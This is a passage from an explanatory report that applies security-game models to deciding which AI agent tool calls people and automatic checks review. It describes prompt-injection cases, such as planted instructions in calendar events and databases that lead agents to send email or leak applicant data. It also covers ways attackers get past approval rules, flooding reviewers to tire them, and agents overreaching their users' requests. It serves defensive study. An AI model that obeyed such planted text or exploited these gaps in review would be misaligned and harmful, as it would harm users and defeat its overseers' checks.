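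The experts wrote formulas that calculate payoffs from conditions such as the day's passenger numbers, so nobody had to enter the payoffs by hand. The formulas are confidential. Jain and colleagues say they would ideally have got the attackers' payoffs from the attackers themselves, but had to rely on the experts' reading of intelligence.

The air marshals had too many targets for experts to value one at a time. In a test with 2,571 flights, entering four payoffs for each would have required 10,284 numbers. Instead, users of IRIS entered values for the attributes that flights share, and the system calculated each flight's payoffs from those. This took 114 numbers, regardless of the number of flights. For PROTECT, a contracted firm of risk analysts valued the targets in Boston's port by the economic damage, injuries and deaths that an attack could cause.

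All these numbers are estimates, and Taylor and colleagues warn that the schedule a security game produces can be very sensitive to errors in them. But when they tested ARMOR by quadrupling the police's losses from successful attacks, the schedule stayed the same with one or three checkpoints. With two, it changed slightly but was worth as much to the police as before.

This is less reassuring than it sounds, because the test changed numbers that barely affect the solution. In the basic game with one kind of attacker, the defender's losses matter only for breaking ties, as the mailbox example showed. They matter somewhat more in ARMOR, which plans for several kinds of attacker at once. But multiplying all the police's losses by four doesn't change which successful attack they fear most, and the test didn't change the attackers' payoffs.

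Pita and colleagues did vary how common each of two types of attacker was, and the schedule barely changed as one type's share went from 10% to 90%. The police could therefore be quite wrong about which type was more likely to attack and still have nearly the same schedule, as long as they were right about what each type wanted.

An error about what attackers want does more damage. In the zero-sum version of the four-tool example, valuing email at 6 when it is worth 9 lets the attacker get 5.33, while the best allocation allows 3.87.

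### What could supply the numbers for an agent

A company has better information about some of its agent's tools than the police had about terrorists. The clearest case is a payment tool with a transaction limit. If the bank refuses any payment over €2,000, the company can't lose more than that to one fraudulent payment, and since the attacker receives what the company loses, the same number can be used for both sides' payoffs. A daily limit caps the total loss from several payments in one day.

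Whether the company can undo an action matters nearly as much. It can delete a false calendar entry in seconds, so the loss is small even if the entry caused some confusion, but it should count the full loss for a leaked mailbox because it can't take that back. Many organisations label documents as public, internal or confidential, and these labels give a rough scale for the harm of sending one out.

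Labels and undo buttons mostly indicate what the company could lose, but the game depends more on what attackers could gain. For anything other than money, the two can differ greatly. The theft of a folder of customer records may cost the company a large fine, while the records may sell for very little on the black market.

Records of past incidents give some idea of what attackers want. The theft through Grok and Bankrbot shows that people will go to some trouble to empty a cryptocurrency wallet. But few such records exist so far, and they include only the attacks that somebody noticed. They also reflect the defences of the time, so a tool that no one has attacked may be worthless to attackers or may just have been well guarded. Inferring payoffs from observed attacks is a separate problem.

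The method used for IRIS would suit an agent well. The company could score a few attributes, such as the amount, whether the recipient is new, how confidential the data are and whether anyone can reverse the action, instead of valuing thousands of possible calls. Staff may well disagree about the scores, but they may find it easier to agree that an attacker would rather have the mailbox than the calendar, without saying by how much. Wang and Bier use partial rankings of this kind from experts to estimate how much weight terrorists give to each attribute of a target (*Optimal Defensive Allocations in the Face of Uncertain Terrorist Preferences*, 2012).

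### Planning without exact payoffs

The simplest response to unknown payoffs is to assume the game is zero-sum. The company then needs only its own losses, which it knows best. PROTECT's developers did this as a first step, and An and colleagues explain that modelling the two sides' payoffs separately would have required more information. The resulting allocation is the maximin strategy, which guarantees the company a minimum payoff whatever the attacker does.

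To get this guarantee, the company has to guard things that perhaps nobody wants to attack. In the earlier mailbox example, doing so roughly doubled its average loss compared with the equilibrium for a correctly judged attacker. The guarantee also covers only the targets on the list.

If the company knows roughly what attackers want, it can do better by using ranges. In *Security Games with Interval Uncertainty*, Kiekintveld, Islam and Kreinovich assume that each payoff lies in an interval, because the usual alternative, a game with many types of attacker and a probability for each, becomes too slow to solve in many applications. The defender then picks the allocation with the best result under the least favourable payoffs in the intervals.

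Planning for the least favourable case can be too cautious, so some researchers minimise regret instead. Regret is the difference between the results of the chosen allocation and the best allocation for the true payoffs. *Machine Learning Techniques for Stackelberg Security Games* (2016), a survey, describes a method for allocating wildlife patrols to minimise the largest possible regret.

The four-tool example shows how the approaches differ. Suppose again that the game is zero-sum, and that the company knows the value of every tool except email, whose value is between 6 and 9.

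| Plan | Coverage of payments, email and command line | Attacker's payoff if email is worth 6 | Attacker's payoff if email is worth 9 | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assume 6 | 56%, 33%, 11% | 3.33 | 5.33 | 1.47 |
| Assume the worst, 9 | 51%, 47%, 2% | 3.87 | 3.87 | 0.53 |
| Minimise the largest regret | 52%, 43%, 5% | 3.72 | 4.26 | 0.39 |

The company loses 0.53 if it assumes the worst and email turns out to be worth only 6, but it can lose 1.47 if it wrongly assumes 6. Minimising regret protects slightly less in the worst case and gives a better result in the mild one. Either robust plan is clearly better than trusting the low estimate, and the choice between them matters much less.

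The company can also use regret to judge whether its estimates are good enough. *Augmented Probability Simulation Methods for Sequential Games* (2019) proposes that the defender set a limit on acceptable regret, then check the planned allocation against many plausible versions of the attacker's preferences. If the largest regret stays below the limit, the uncertainty doesn't matter much and the defender can keep the plan. The company might accept a regret of 0.5 and go ahead without finding out what its mailbox is worth.

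Robust methods help much less when the range is wide. Suppose email could be worth anything up to 30. Planning for the worst case then puts 73% coverage on email, 27% on payments and none on the command line. If email is actually worth 6, the attacker targets payments and gets 6.73, which is hardly better for the company than the 7 the attacker would get if staff reviewed a quarter of the calls to every tool. The company would then gain more from limiting what the email tool can reach, so that no attack through it could be worth 30, than from a better way of calculating coverage.

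## Human review and how detection falls with workload

In the four-tool example so far, a reviewer recognises every attack they inspect, so the company can treat every inspected call as safe and only has to decide which calls to inspect. In practice, people who approve an agent's actions miss a lot, and they may miss more as the number of requests grows.

### The example with imperfect reviewers

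The detection rate d is the probability that an inspection recognises an attack. An attack on a tool with coverage c fails with probability dc, the tool's effective coverage, so the attacker's expected payoff is R − dc(R + P). If d is 0.6, the expected payoff from attacking payments is 10 − 7.2c, compared with 10 − 12c under perfect detection.

The company does best to concentrate its reviews on payments, with a coverage of 0.73, and email, with 0.27. It leaves the command line unreviewed because an attack there is worth only 4 to the attacker even without reviews. The attacker's payoff rises from 3.33 to 4.72. If the company wrongly believed its reviewers were perfect and kept the old coverages, an attack on payments would be worth 6.

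Adding reviewers helps only up to a point. Even if staff review every payment once, an attack on payments is still worth 10 − 12d, where d is the detection rate, or 2.8 when d is 0.6. The attack stops being worthwhile only when d reaches 5/6, so below that rate, reviewing each payment once cannot deter it, however many reviewers there are.

Reviewers may also be better at judging some tools than others. If they recognise 80% of malicious payments but only 30% of malicious emails, the best coverages are 53% for payments and 47% for email. Email gets more reviews than before, even though each one is less likely to catch an attack, because otherwise the attacker would target email.

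### When products ask for approval

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study of 86 deployed systems, 74% of which relied mainly on human evaluation. But few products allocate approval requests even roughly as the game recommends. Wang and colleagues list the rules that made products pause and ask a person as of April 2026. An attacker has an obvious way around each of these rules.

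| What triggers a request | Example | How an attacker could respond |
|---|---|---|
| Every command | Claude Code's default at the time | Hide the attack among many harmless requests |
| Leaving the sandbox | Codex, GitHub Copilot's agent mode | Do the harm inside the sandbox |
| A risk estimate above a threshold | Cursor | Keep the estimate low |
| A known dangerous pattern | Claude Code's list of blocked commands | Get the same effect with another command |
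| The user's own rules | Copilot's command-line tool | Use something the user has already allowed |
| The agent's own doubt | Microsoft Agent Framework | Give the agent a convincing reason |

Some products also have fixed tiers. Cursor lets an administrator decide whether to allow each kind of action, warn about it, require a further check or forbid it. None of the listed triggers is random, so an attacker who learns the rule can choose a tool call that won't be sent to a person for review.

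In August 2026, after the survey, Anthropic began making an automatic check the default in Claude Code for most individual and team plans. With the check on, a person has to approve actions only when the agent asks directly, or after the check has blocked three actions in a row or twenty in a session.

### How often people catch a bad action

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, from March 2026, reported that users accept 93% of permission requests. By August the company's figure was 97%. These rates don't measure how often users detect malicious requests. If one request in a thousand is malicious, a perfect reviewer will approve 99.9% of all requests.

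Measuring detection requires planting bad actions and counting how many of them reviewers stop. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment that did this with 1,053 paid professional testers. They used Claude Code in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it.

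In the four-tool example, the company's best plan with such reviewers is to check every payment and nothing else. An attack on payments would still be worth 8.37, compared with 10 if nobody reviewed anything.

The true rate for people at work is probably higher, because the testers were not protecting their own code or data and so had little to lose by clicking through. Anthropic also used the result to justify replacing manual approval with its own automatic check, which blocked 89% of the same commands. Still, the command was clearly dangerous, and a real attacker would try to make it look innocent.

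A smaller experiment found much better detection. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Ting Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an assistant through a scripted day of 18 actions. Seven actions went beyond what the user asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 lounge pass. The 34 participants who had to approve every action blocked about 60% of those seven, close to the rate in the example. They spent about eight seconds on each request.

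Only 21% of participants approved a public post saying the user was travelling, but 88% approved a phone call to the airport to confirm a flight. Some approvals may not have been mistakes, since a participant might have wanted the lounge pass. The assistant also came up with the extra actions itself, whereas an attacker would have chosen them to do harm.

A shorter queue did not help in this study. For another 44 participants, a model approved eight of the harmless actions automatically, which left ten requests instead of 18. They approved 46% of the seven unwanted actions, compared with 40% for those who saw everything. The remaining 35 participants wrote standing rules for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each. They set 114 of their 140 rules to "ask". When the assistant then asked about the unwanted actions, they approved 67%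 of them. Ting Yan assigned some of this group after the random assignment had ended, so the comparison with the other two groups is less reliable.

People may not notice how much they miss. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 participants did programming tasks with an agent that sometimes introduced defects with no visible sign of failure. Those who missed a defect were often highly confident. They ran generic checks that could not have exposed the defect, and some misread evidence of it.

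### Approval in reports of real damage

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) examines 290 public reports of agents misusing access to files, including wiped drives and leaked passwords. User review played a part in 105 of the reports. In 80 of these, the user had let actions run automatically, and in 31, the request contained too little information for the user to judge it. Some reports fell into both groups.

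Most of the damage for which users were partly responsible thus involved actions nobody looked at. Users often turn approval off because they would otherwise have to answer hundreds of requests in a session. According to Anthropic, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started with permission requests switched off, and about half of active command-line users had written a rule that let some shell commands run without approval.

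The real coverage in the game can therefore be much lower than the coverage a company sets. For example, if the policy sends every payment for review to a user who has clicked "don't ask again", the real coverage of payments is zero.

The 290 reports don't show how often reviewers detect attacks, because people rarely report an attack they refused to approve. Only 21 reports involved prompt injection, and most of the others involved the agent's own mistakes. An attacker would have more reason than a mistaken agent to choose an action that looks routine.

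### Whether attention wears out

Anthropic's testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. Fatigue is the obvious explanation, though the testers who reached 50 requests may also have been the ones who clicked fastest from the start.

Reviewers of agent-written code also become more lenient over months. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) studied 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten code changes from agents on GitHub. The approval rate rose from 30.1% in the first half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the second half. The average number of comments on specific lines fell by 22% between the earliest tenth of reviews and the latest tenth. Approval of changes written by people fell over the same period in the same projects, so the reviewers had not become more lenient in general.

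Growing trust could explain the rise in approvals as well as habit could. All the main agents received updates during the study, and if their code improved, reviewers were right to approve more of it. Yu and colleagues think habit fits better, because the reviewers whose approval rose most also cut their comments most. But someone with good reason to trust an agent would probably write fewer comments too. The study didn't measure the code's quality, so it can't separate the two explanations. It also didn't measure how many attacks the reviewers would have missed.

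### A simulated reviewer who tires

Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, asks how many actions an agent should escalate if human reviewers become fatigued. The study uses 125 actions of a coding agent, chosen to include many hard cases, such as disguised dangerous commands and harmless commands that looked frightening. Turan labelled 42 of the actions safe, 52 in need of approval and 31 forbidden.

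These labels are open to dispute. A language model played three reviewers, one cautious, one pragmatic and one strict about compliance, who each classified the same actions. Their agreement was 0.52 on Fleiss' kappa, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement. The pragmatic reviewer called 87 actions safe, while the cautious one called only 45 safe. The majority view matched Turan's labels 74% of the time. Real reviewers might agree more or less than these simulated ones.

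Reviewers usually can't see who wrote the instruction behind a call, so they have to judge how risky the call looks. The detection rate then depends on which reviewer gets the request. Suppose one of the company's reviewers recognises 90% of attacks and another 30%, for an average of 60%. If the two work separate shifts and the attacker knows who works when, an attack on payments during the weaker reviewer's shift is worth 7.36 to the attacker instead of 4.72. Assigning each request to a reviewer at random would remove this advantage.

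In Turan's simulation, a guard gives every action a risk score, escalates those above a threshold and lets the others run. No person took part. The fatigue is simulated, and Turan assumed the shape of the curve instead of measuring it. After n reviews, the reviewer catches a dangerous action with probability

max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, n − C)).

C is the number of reviews the person can do before tiring. The reviewer's detection rate is 100% for the first C reviews, then falls by two percentage points with each further review until it levels off at 20%.

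| Reviews before tiring (C) | Best share to escalate | Dangerous actions missed at that share | Dangerous actions missed if the guard escalates everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Escalating too few actions lets dangerous ones run unseen, and escalating too many tires the reviewer, so the best share to escalate lies in between. Turan acknowledges that this result follows directly from the assumed curve.

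Under the formula, escalating one more dangerous action always raises the expected number caught, because even an exhausted reviewer catches a fifth of dangerous actions. Escalating a harmless action catches nothing and tires the reviewer, who is then less likely to catch later dangerous ones. Full escalation does badly in the simulation only because it adds harmless actions that a good filter would have left out.

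The best shares of 64% to 72% don't carry over to real agents, because two-thirds of Turan's actions were dangerous or needed approval, while nearly all of a normal agent's calls are harmless. The assumption that a fresh reviewer is perfect is also much too optimistic, because Anthropic's testers missed about five in six dangerous commands early in their sessions.

### More reviews can leave the company worse off

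In the standard security game, extra inspections never hurt the defender. The detection rate is fixed, so each one either lowers the attacker's payoff or does nothing. Extra inspections can hurt the defender if reviewers get worse at detecting attacks as they review more.

Suppose the assistant makes 100 calls a day, 25 with each tool. The staff recognise 90% of attacks if they do 25 reviews a day, and the rate falls steadily to 40% at 50 reviews. These numbers are invented. The table gives the result of the best allocation for each workload when each call gets at most one review.

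| Reviews a day | Detection rate | Attacker's best payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.9 | 3.60 |
| 35 | 0.7 | 3.39 |
| 45 | 0.5 | 4.00 |
| 50 | 0.4 | 5.20 |

Going from 25 reviews to 35 helps a little, because the extra reviews outweigh the loss of attention. At 50 reviews, the company has doubled its budget from 1 to 2 but does much worse than it did at 25. The staff can check every payment, but no tool can have effective coverage above 0.4, so an attack on payments is worth 5.2. About six email reviews are enough to make email no better for the attacker than payments, and the other 19 achieve nothing.

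The company could use some of the spare reviews to check payments twice. If the second reviewer's misses were independent of the first's, the best mixture would lower the attacker's payoff to 4.06, which is still worse for the company than 25 careful reviews. The misses are also unlikely to be independent, because two tired people are likely to miss the same well-disguised attack.

The mathematics changes only slightly. For any fixed number of reviews, the detection rate is constant, so the company can solve the game as before. It can then repeat the calculation for different numbers of reviews and pick the best, much as a hospital in an audit game can try different levels of punishment. A company that knows how its detection rate falls with workload would stop at about 35 reviews a day and leave the rest of its review capacity unused.

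Learning how detection falls with workload is harder. The company also can no longer assume that reviewing one tool leaves detection on the others unaffected. In the standard game, checking a calendar entry wastes one review. If the reviewer's attention declines with each review, the check also makes the reviewer slightly worse at judging the next payment.

### Flooding the queue

An attacker who knows that detection falls with workload can tire the reviewers on purpose. Suppose the company has planned for 25 reviews a day and checks 59% of payments, 33% of emails and 7% of commands. An injection first makes the assistant send 75 harmless emails. Staff have to review a third of them, which doubles the day's reviews to 50 and lowers the detection rate to 0.4. An attack on payments is then worth 7.16 to the attacker instead of 3.60.

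An attacker would gain nothing by flooding the calendar, because the company doesn't review it. Any tool the company reviews, even partly, gives the attacker a way to add to the reviewers' workload, which is another reason not to check things that hardly matter.

Turan simulates the same kind of attack on a reviewer who starts to tire after 25 reviews. With a strict guard that escalates 88% of routine actions, the attack succeeds 40% of the time after the attacker adds 50 harmless actions, and eventually 80% of the time. With a lenient guard that escalates 26%, the attack starts to succeed only after the attacker has added about 100 harmless actions. By about 250, the lenient guard does no better than the strict one.

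The lenient guard's early record covers only attacks that reach the reviewer. A malicious action that scores below the threshold runs without review, so the attacker doesn't need to flood the reviewer.

### What a company can do about it

The simplest way to avoid overloading reviewers is to cap the number of requests each person sees. If requests above the cap run without review, an attacker can fill the queue and then attack unreviewed. If they wait until the next day, an attacker can use the same method to halt the agent. A limit per task partly avoids these problems, because the harness can stop a task that produces an unusual number of requests before it uses up the reviewers' attention. Automatic filters can shorten the queue further.

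The company can't choose the cap from the agent's accuracy alone. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* describes two systems whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach 76% reliability, one needed people to review 39.2% of its work and the other 29.6%. A cap also doesn't help catch attacks that a fresh reviewer would miss.

Rotating reviewers reduces each person's workload. In Turan's model, one person with a capacity of 25 does badly with 80 reviews, but four such people doing 20 each review perfectly. Yu and colleagues recommend rotation for code review, though they didn't test it. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests moving people between work with and without AI, and dropping productivity targets that discourage scrutiny. It also recommends that the person who approves an action should not benefit from it. A company with a review team can arrange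 this, but the usual reviewer of a coding agent is the programmer who wants the task finished.

Presenting requests more clearly might raise the detection rate itself. According to Wang and colleagues, some products ask for permission with almost no context, and many coding tools show only the raw command. Zhong and colleagues give the example of "python3 setup.py", which looks routine but runs whatever code the script contains. They built a file system that holds back an agent's changes and lists the altered files, so the user can judge the effects together at the end. On 112 routine tasks, agents using it succeeded as often as before and interrupted the user less. The user still has to approve access to secrets in advance, because nobody can undo a leak.

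Users seem to look harder at some kinds of request. Anthropic found that they reject 39% of the plans Claude Code proposes, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. People can reject a plan just because they would prefer another, so the difference doesn't show that they would notice an attack in one. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) found that software practitioners cared whether an action matched what they had wanted and whether they could undo it. A request could state both, along with where the agent got its reason for acting. A reviewer of the third refund described by Liu and colleagues would have needed that last detail.

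Planted test cases would let the company measure its detection rate instead of assuming one. The harness would occasionally show a reviewer a fake malicious request and record the answer. Nothing would run even if the reviewer approved it. Anthropic's experiment worked this way. About 90 planted requests would be enough to estimate a rate near 0.6 to within ten percentage points. With more, the company could compare detection rates across tools, reviewers and times of day, and replace Turan's assumed curve with its own.

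Yu and colleagues also suggest investigating long runs of approvals. This makes sense for code review, where reviewers approve fewer than half of the changes, but it would work badly for tool calls. If 97% of requests are harmless, even a perfect reviewer has about a one in five chance of approving the next 50 in a row. A planted request can show whether a reviewer has stopped reading, as long as it is about as hard to recognise as a real attack.

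## Automatic checks, sandboxes and logs

Inspections have been scarce in every version of the game so far. Human attention is scarce, but software can check a tool call much faster than the agent can produce one. A company that can check every call may not need to choose which ones to inspect. A company can also reduce the gain from an attack, or find the damage later and repair it.

### Checking each call against a plan

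A user's request usually shows which tools the agent will need. *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (Shavit, 2026) uses this to check the agent's tool calls. Before the agent reads anything from outside, a language model turns the request and the list of available tools into a plan, called an intent graph. The plan lists which tools the task needs, which arguments the request already fixes, and which steps must come before others. Ordinary code then compares every call with the plan. Making the plan takes a median of 3.6 seconds per task, while checking a call takes 5.7 microseconds.

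In one test, a user asks who else is invited to a networking event. The plan contains only calendar and contact lookups. The event's description contains a planted instruction to email an outsider, and the agent tries to obey it. The audit blocks the email because the plan has no step for sending one.

Shavit used AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents do office, banking, travel and messaging tasks while reading text with planted instructions. The test replayed logs of GPT-4o, a model from 2024, covering 97 tasks and 629 injection scenarios. These are the results for the 76 tasks that Shavit kept out of the design work:

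| What the audit checks | Attacks that succeed | Harmless tasks with at least one false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 45.7% | 0% |
| Tool | 10.2% | 16.2% |
| Tool and arguments | 5.5% | 32.9% |
| Tool, arguments and order | 3.3% | 40.4% |

The list of tools provides most of the protection. The check on order prevents few further attacks and disrupts many harmless tasks, because agents often take steps in a sensible order that differs from the plan. At least 15% of harmless tasks also need a tool that the plan leaves out.

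Many false alarms came from calls that only read the user's own data. Shavit tried letting these through, since reading a mailbox does no harm until the agent sends the contents somewhere. With this exemption and no check on order, 4.3% of attacks reached a harmful step. The audit blocked a call in 8.8% of harmless tasks and still flagged one in about a quarter of them. Web page fetches could not be exempt, because the page's address can carry stolen data out.

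The audit can send flagged calls to a slower model, the guardian, which decides whether the task needs them. The guardian receives the request, the plan and the earlier calls, but not what the tools returned, so text planted in those results can't reach it directly. In the version of the audit that exempts lookups and ignores order, the guardian cleared 7 of 28 false alarms and none of 226 harmful calls. The share of harmless tasks with a false alarm fell from 27.6% to 21.1%. Each decision took about 3.6 seconds, about 600,000 times as long as the basic check.

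These figures estimate what the audit would have stopped in old logs, assuming that an attack ends when the audit withholds a call. A live agent might find another route. Shavit tried a live pilot with a newer model, GPT-5.2, but none of 20 attacks succeeded even without the audit, so the pilot couldn't test whether the audit prevents attacks. A simpler defence also did well in live runs with GPT-4o. When a model picked the relevant tools before the agent started, 6.5% of attacks succeeded and the agent completed as many tasks as without this defence.

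Shavit didn't test attacks designed to get past the audit. The third refund in the attack by Liu and colleagues would probably have passed, because the task called for refunds and the user hadn't said which customers should get them.

### Two filters that judge the call itself

A filter can also check a call for signs of an attack without comparing it to a plan. *AEGIS* (Yuan, Su and Zhao, 2026) describes a filter that searches a call's arguments for 22 patterns typical of attacks, such as commands that delete a database. It adds a median of 8.3 milliseconds per call. In testing, it stopped all 48 attacks and raised 6 false alarms on 500 harmless calls. The attacks used known techniques of the kind the patterns describe, so the result is only weak evidence that the filter would stop new ones.

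Anthropic uses a language model for the automatic check in Claude Code. Calls that only read files skip the check, and so do edits inside the user's project, which the user can inspect and reverse. Most other calls go to a quick first stage that answers yes or no and leans towards blocking. If that stage flags a call, the model reasons about it before deciding. Like Shavit's guardian, the model sees the user's messages and the agent's calls but not the tools' output. It also doesn't see the agent's own explanations, which might lead it to approve something dangerous.

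| | Harmless calls blocked | Real overreach missed | Invented data thefts missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage only | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The 10,000 harmless calls were real ones by Anthropic's staff. The 17% is a rough figure because it comes from only 52 cases of overreach, in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the model identified the danger but misclassified the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a request to "clean up" a code change does not give an agent permission to overwrite the project's history.

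The second stage therefore removes about 95% of the false alarms but lets through roughly three times as many dangerous calls as the first stage alone. Anthropic accepted this tradeoff because users would switch off a filter that constantly interrupted harmless work.

Later tests better show how the check handles deliberate attacks. The safety company Apollo Research inserted invented attacks into real coding sessions. Anthropic used some of the results to improve the check, and reports that the share of attacks missed fell from 12% to 7%. In a separate test that Anthropic commissioned, none of 720 injection attempts succeeded against its models with the check on. But only 0.09% succeeded with it off, so the models resisted nearly all attempts without its help.

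The same test is more informative about OpenAI's Codex, which has a similar automatic review. Attacks on the model GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 19.03% of the time with full access and 5.83% of the time with the review on, a reduction of about 70%.

### What stays scarce

In the game, a check on every call gives every tool a coverage of 1, so only the detection rate matters. Suppose the company's check recognises 70% of attacks on each of the assistant's four tools. An attack on payments is then worth 10 − 0.7 × 12 = 1.60 to the attacker, even without any human review. Without the check, perfect reviewers who looked at a quarter of all calls could only reduce the attacker's payoff to 3.33.

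If staff recognised every attack that the software missed, they would have to review 44% of payments and 17% of emails to make every attack worthless. That is about 15% of all calls, compared with 65% without the software. If they recognised only 60% of the missed attacks, they would have to review just over 25% of all calls, which is almost exactly what they can manage.

This calculation treats 70% as the chance that any given attack fails. But a 70% rate measured on test attacks may mean that 70% of them always fail and the other 30% always work. An attacker who can find out which ones work will use only those. The software's effective coverage against that attacker is then zero, and the best payoff goes back to 3.33. Random human review keeps its value because the attacker can't learn in advance which calls a person will review.

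The other difficulty is false alarms. A company whose agents make 100,000 calls a day would get about 400 false alarms from Anthropic's full check and 8,500 from its first stage alone. People took eight seconds per request in Ting Yan's experiment. At that rate, reading the false alarms would take less than an hour a day with the full check and 19 hours with the first stage alone. If one call in 10,000 is malicious, even the full check raises about 40 false alarms for each attack. People would probably tire of these alarms, as they do with any other queue.

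Returning a blocked call to the agent, as Claude Code usually does, saves reviewers' time but can disrupt useful work. If a task has 25 calls and false alarms are independent, a false alarm rate of 0.4% per call interrupts about 10% of tasks, while a rate of 8.5% interrupts 89%. The agent usually tries another way, but if the task needs the blocked call, somebody has to approve it or the task fails. False alarms disrupt the company's work every day, whether or not anyone attacks.

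Checks by a slower model are also limited, though less than they used to be. If Shavit's guardian examined all 25 calls in a task, the task would take a minute and a half longer. This delay is tolerable for an overnight job but annoying for someone waiting to hear when the next meeting is. The company could run the faster filter on everything and use the game to allocate both the slower checks and human reviews.

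### Making a successful attack worth less

Reviewers and filters raise the chance of stopping an attack. A sandbox instead lowers R, the attacker's payoff from a successful attack. Least privilege, which means giving an agent only the access its task requires, can remove a target.

Suppose the bank caps the assistant's total payments, which reduces the most an attacker can take from 10 to 3. The company's staff can still do the same number of reviews, and they still recognise every attack.

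| | Payments reviewed | Emails reviewed | Commands reviewed | Attacker's best payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 56% | 33% | 11% | 3.33 |
| Limit, same reviews | 56% | 33% | 11% | 3.33 |
| Limit, new reviews | 19% | 49% | 32% | 2.07 |
| No payment tool | – | 57% | 43% | 1.43 |

The limit helps the company only if the staff change which calls they review. Under the old allocation, the attacker was indifferent among payments, email and the command line, so making payments less attractive only sends the attacker to email or the command line. With the limit in place, the staff can move most of their payment-review time to those two tools. Without it, they would have to review 37% of all calls instead of 25% to bring the attacker's payoff down to 2.07.

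The company can also get the full benefit of removing the payment tool by limiting what a payment is worth to 1.43. At or below that value, the attacker prefers email and the command line even if nobody reviews payments. A tighter limit would inconvenience the user without adding protection.

Under the earlier rule of reviewing every payment above €500, a large payment is still possible and the company relies on a reviewer to stop it. When the bank refuses large payments, the reviewer's detection rate doesn't matter, but the assistant also can't make a large payment the user wants.

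The command-line equivalent of a payment limit is a restriction on which files the agent can open and which servers it can contact. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* explains why both restrictions are needed. An agent with free access to the network can send out any secret it can read, and one with free access to files can change those that keep it in the sandbox and then reach the network anyway.

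Even a working sandbox leaves some targets exposed. Anthropic's *Sandbox environments* warns that an agent with any network access can leak what it can read, and that an agent allowed to edit a project can damage it. One of Claude Code's sandboxes restricts only shell commands, so Claude Code's file tools and connections to outside tools run directly on the user's machine. A company using that sandbox should lower the value its game assigns to the command line, but not the values of the other tools. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Details How It Contains Claude Across Web, Code, and Cowork* (2026), Anthropic had to revise some of its designs after failures along network routes that the sandbox permitted.

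OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* describes a setting that removes targets. In Lockdown Mode, ChatGPT can browse only stored copies of web pages. No live request leaves OpenAI's network, so an attacker can't use browsing to carry data out. The mode also switches off some other features. OpenAI considers it unnecessary for most users. A planted instruction in a stored page could presumably still distort ChatGPT's answer.

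Access can also change with the task. The Frontier Model Forum suggests granting a permission only when a task needs it and withdrawing it immediately afterwards. Shavit's plans similarly allow an average of about four of the agent's 11 to 28 tools. An attack that arrives during a calendar task then can't reach the payment tool. Temporary permissions work less well for recurring jobs, such as updating a calendar from the inbox every day, because somebody or something has to grant them again each time.

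### Keeping untrusted text out of the plan

CaMeL, a 2025 design, goes further and separates the text an agent reads from its decisions about what to do. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works. One language model sees the user's request and the tool descriptions, and writes a short program that does the task. It never sees what the tools return. When the program needs something from an untrusted text, such as a summary of a web page, it passes the text to another model that has no tools. An interpreter runs the program and tracks where each piece of data came from.

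An instruction hidden in the web page can then spoil the summary but can't add a step to the program. For example, if the user asks the assistant what is on the calendar, an instruction hidden in a meeting invitation can't make it send a payment.

The protection can fail when several such agents work together. In one test, a coordinating agent had to send a summary of job applicants to a colleague on Slack. It fetched the applicants' details from a database in which the researchers had planted an instruction, and put the summary into its request to a messaging agent. The messaging agent treated the whole request as coming from its user, so it wrote the planted instruction into its own program and emailed the applicants' data to an outsider. Peters-Gill and colleagues prevent this by sending instructions and data between agents separately.

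They tested the improved design on a version of AgentDojo for teams of agents, with 949 attacks per model.

| Model | Attacks that succeed without it | Attacks that succeed with it | Harmless tasks completed without it | Harmless tasks completed with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 86.6% | 66.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 69.1% | 52.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.0% | 78.4% | 24.7% |
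| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.0% | 76.3% | 26.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% | 27.8% | 7.2% |

Fable 5 refused many harmless tasks, perhaps because it recognised a security test. On the 45 tasks without refusals, its completion rate fell only from 91% to 84%. On another benchmark, which used industrial maintenance tasks, GPT-5.5's completion rate fell from 88% to 80% and Fable 5's from 88% to 68%.

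Most of the lost tasks failed because the program had to be written before anyone had seen the data. An ordinary agent can take an extra step when it finds something unexpected, but this agent can follow only the branches that the first model wrote in advance. In some failures, an agent couldn't find data for the requested dates and returned data for nearby dates, and the program continued as normal.

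On these numbers, a company using GPT-5.5 would give up a fifth of its tasks to prevent attacks that never succeeded. The numbers probably understate the benefit of the separation. *APPA* (2026) leaves AgentDojo out of its own tests because leading models now resist the benchmark's standard injections without any defence, but Peters-Gill and colleagues cite a large public competition in which attackers found successful injections against every leading model. The separation doesn't depend on the model recognising an attack, so it should also work against injections that no benchmark contains, provided the interpreter works correctly. Peters-Gill and colleagues acknowledge that the current interpreter can miss some indirect ways in which untrusted data affects a result.

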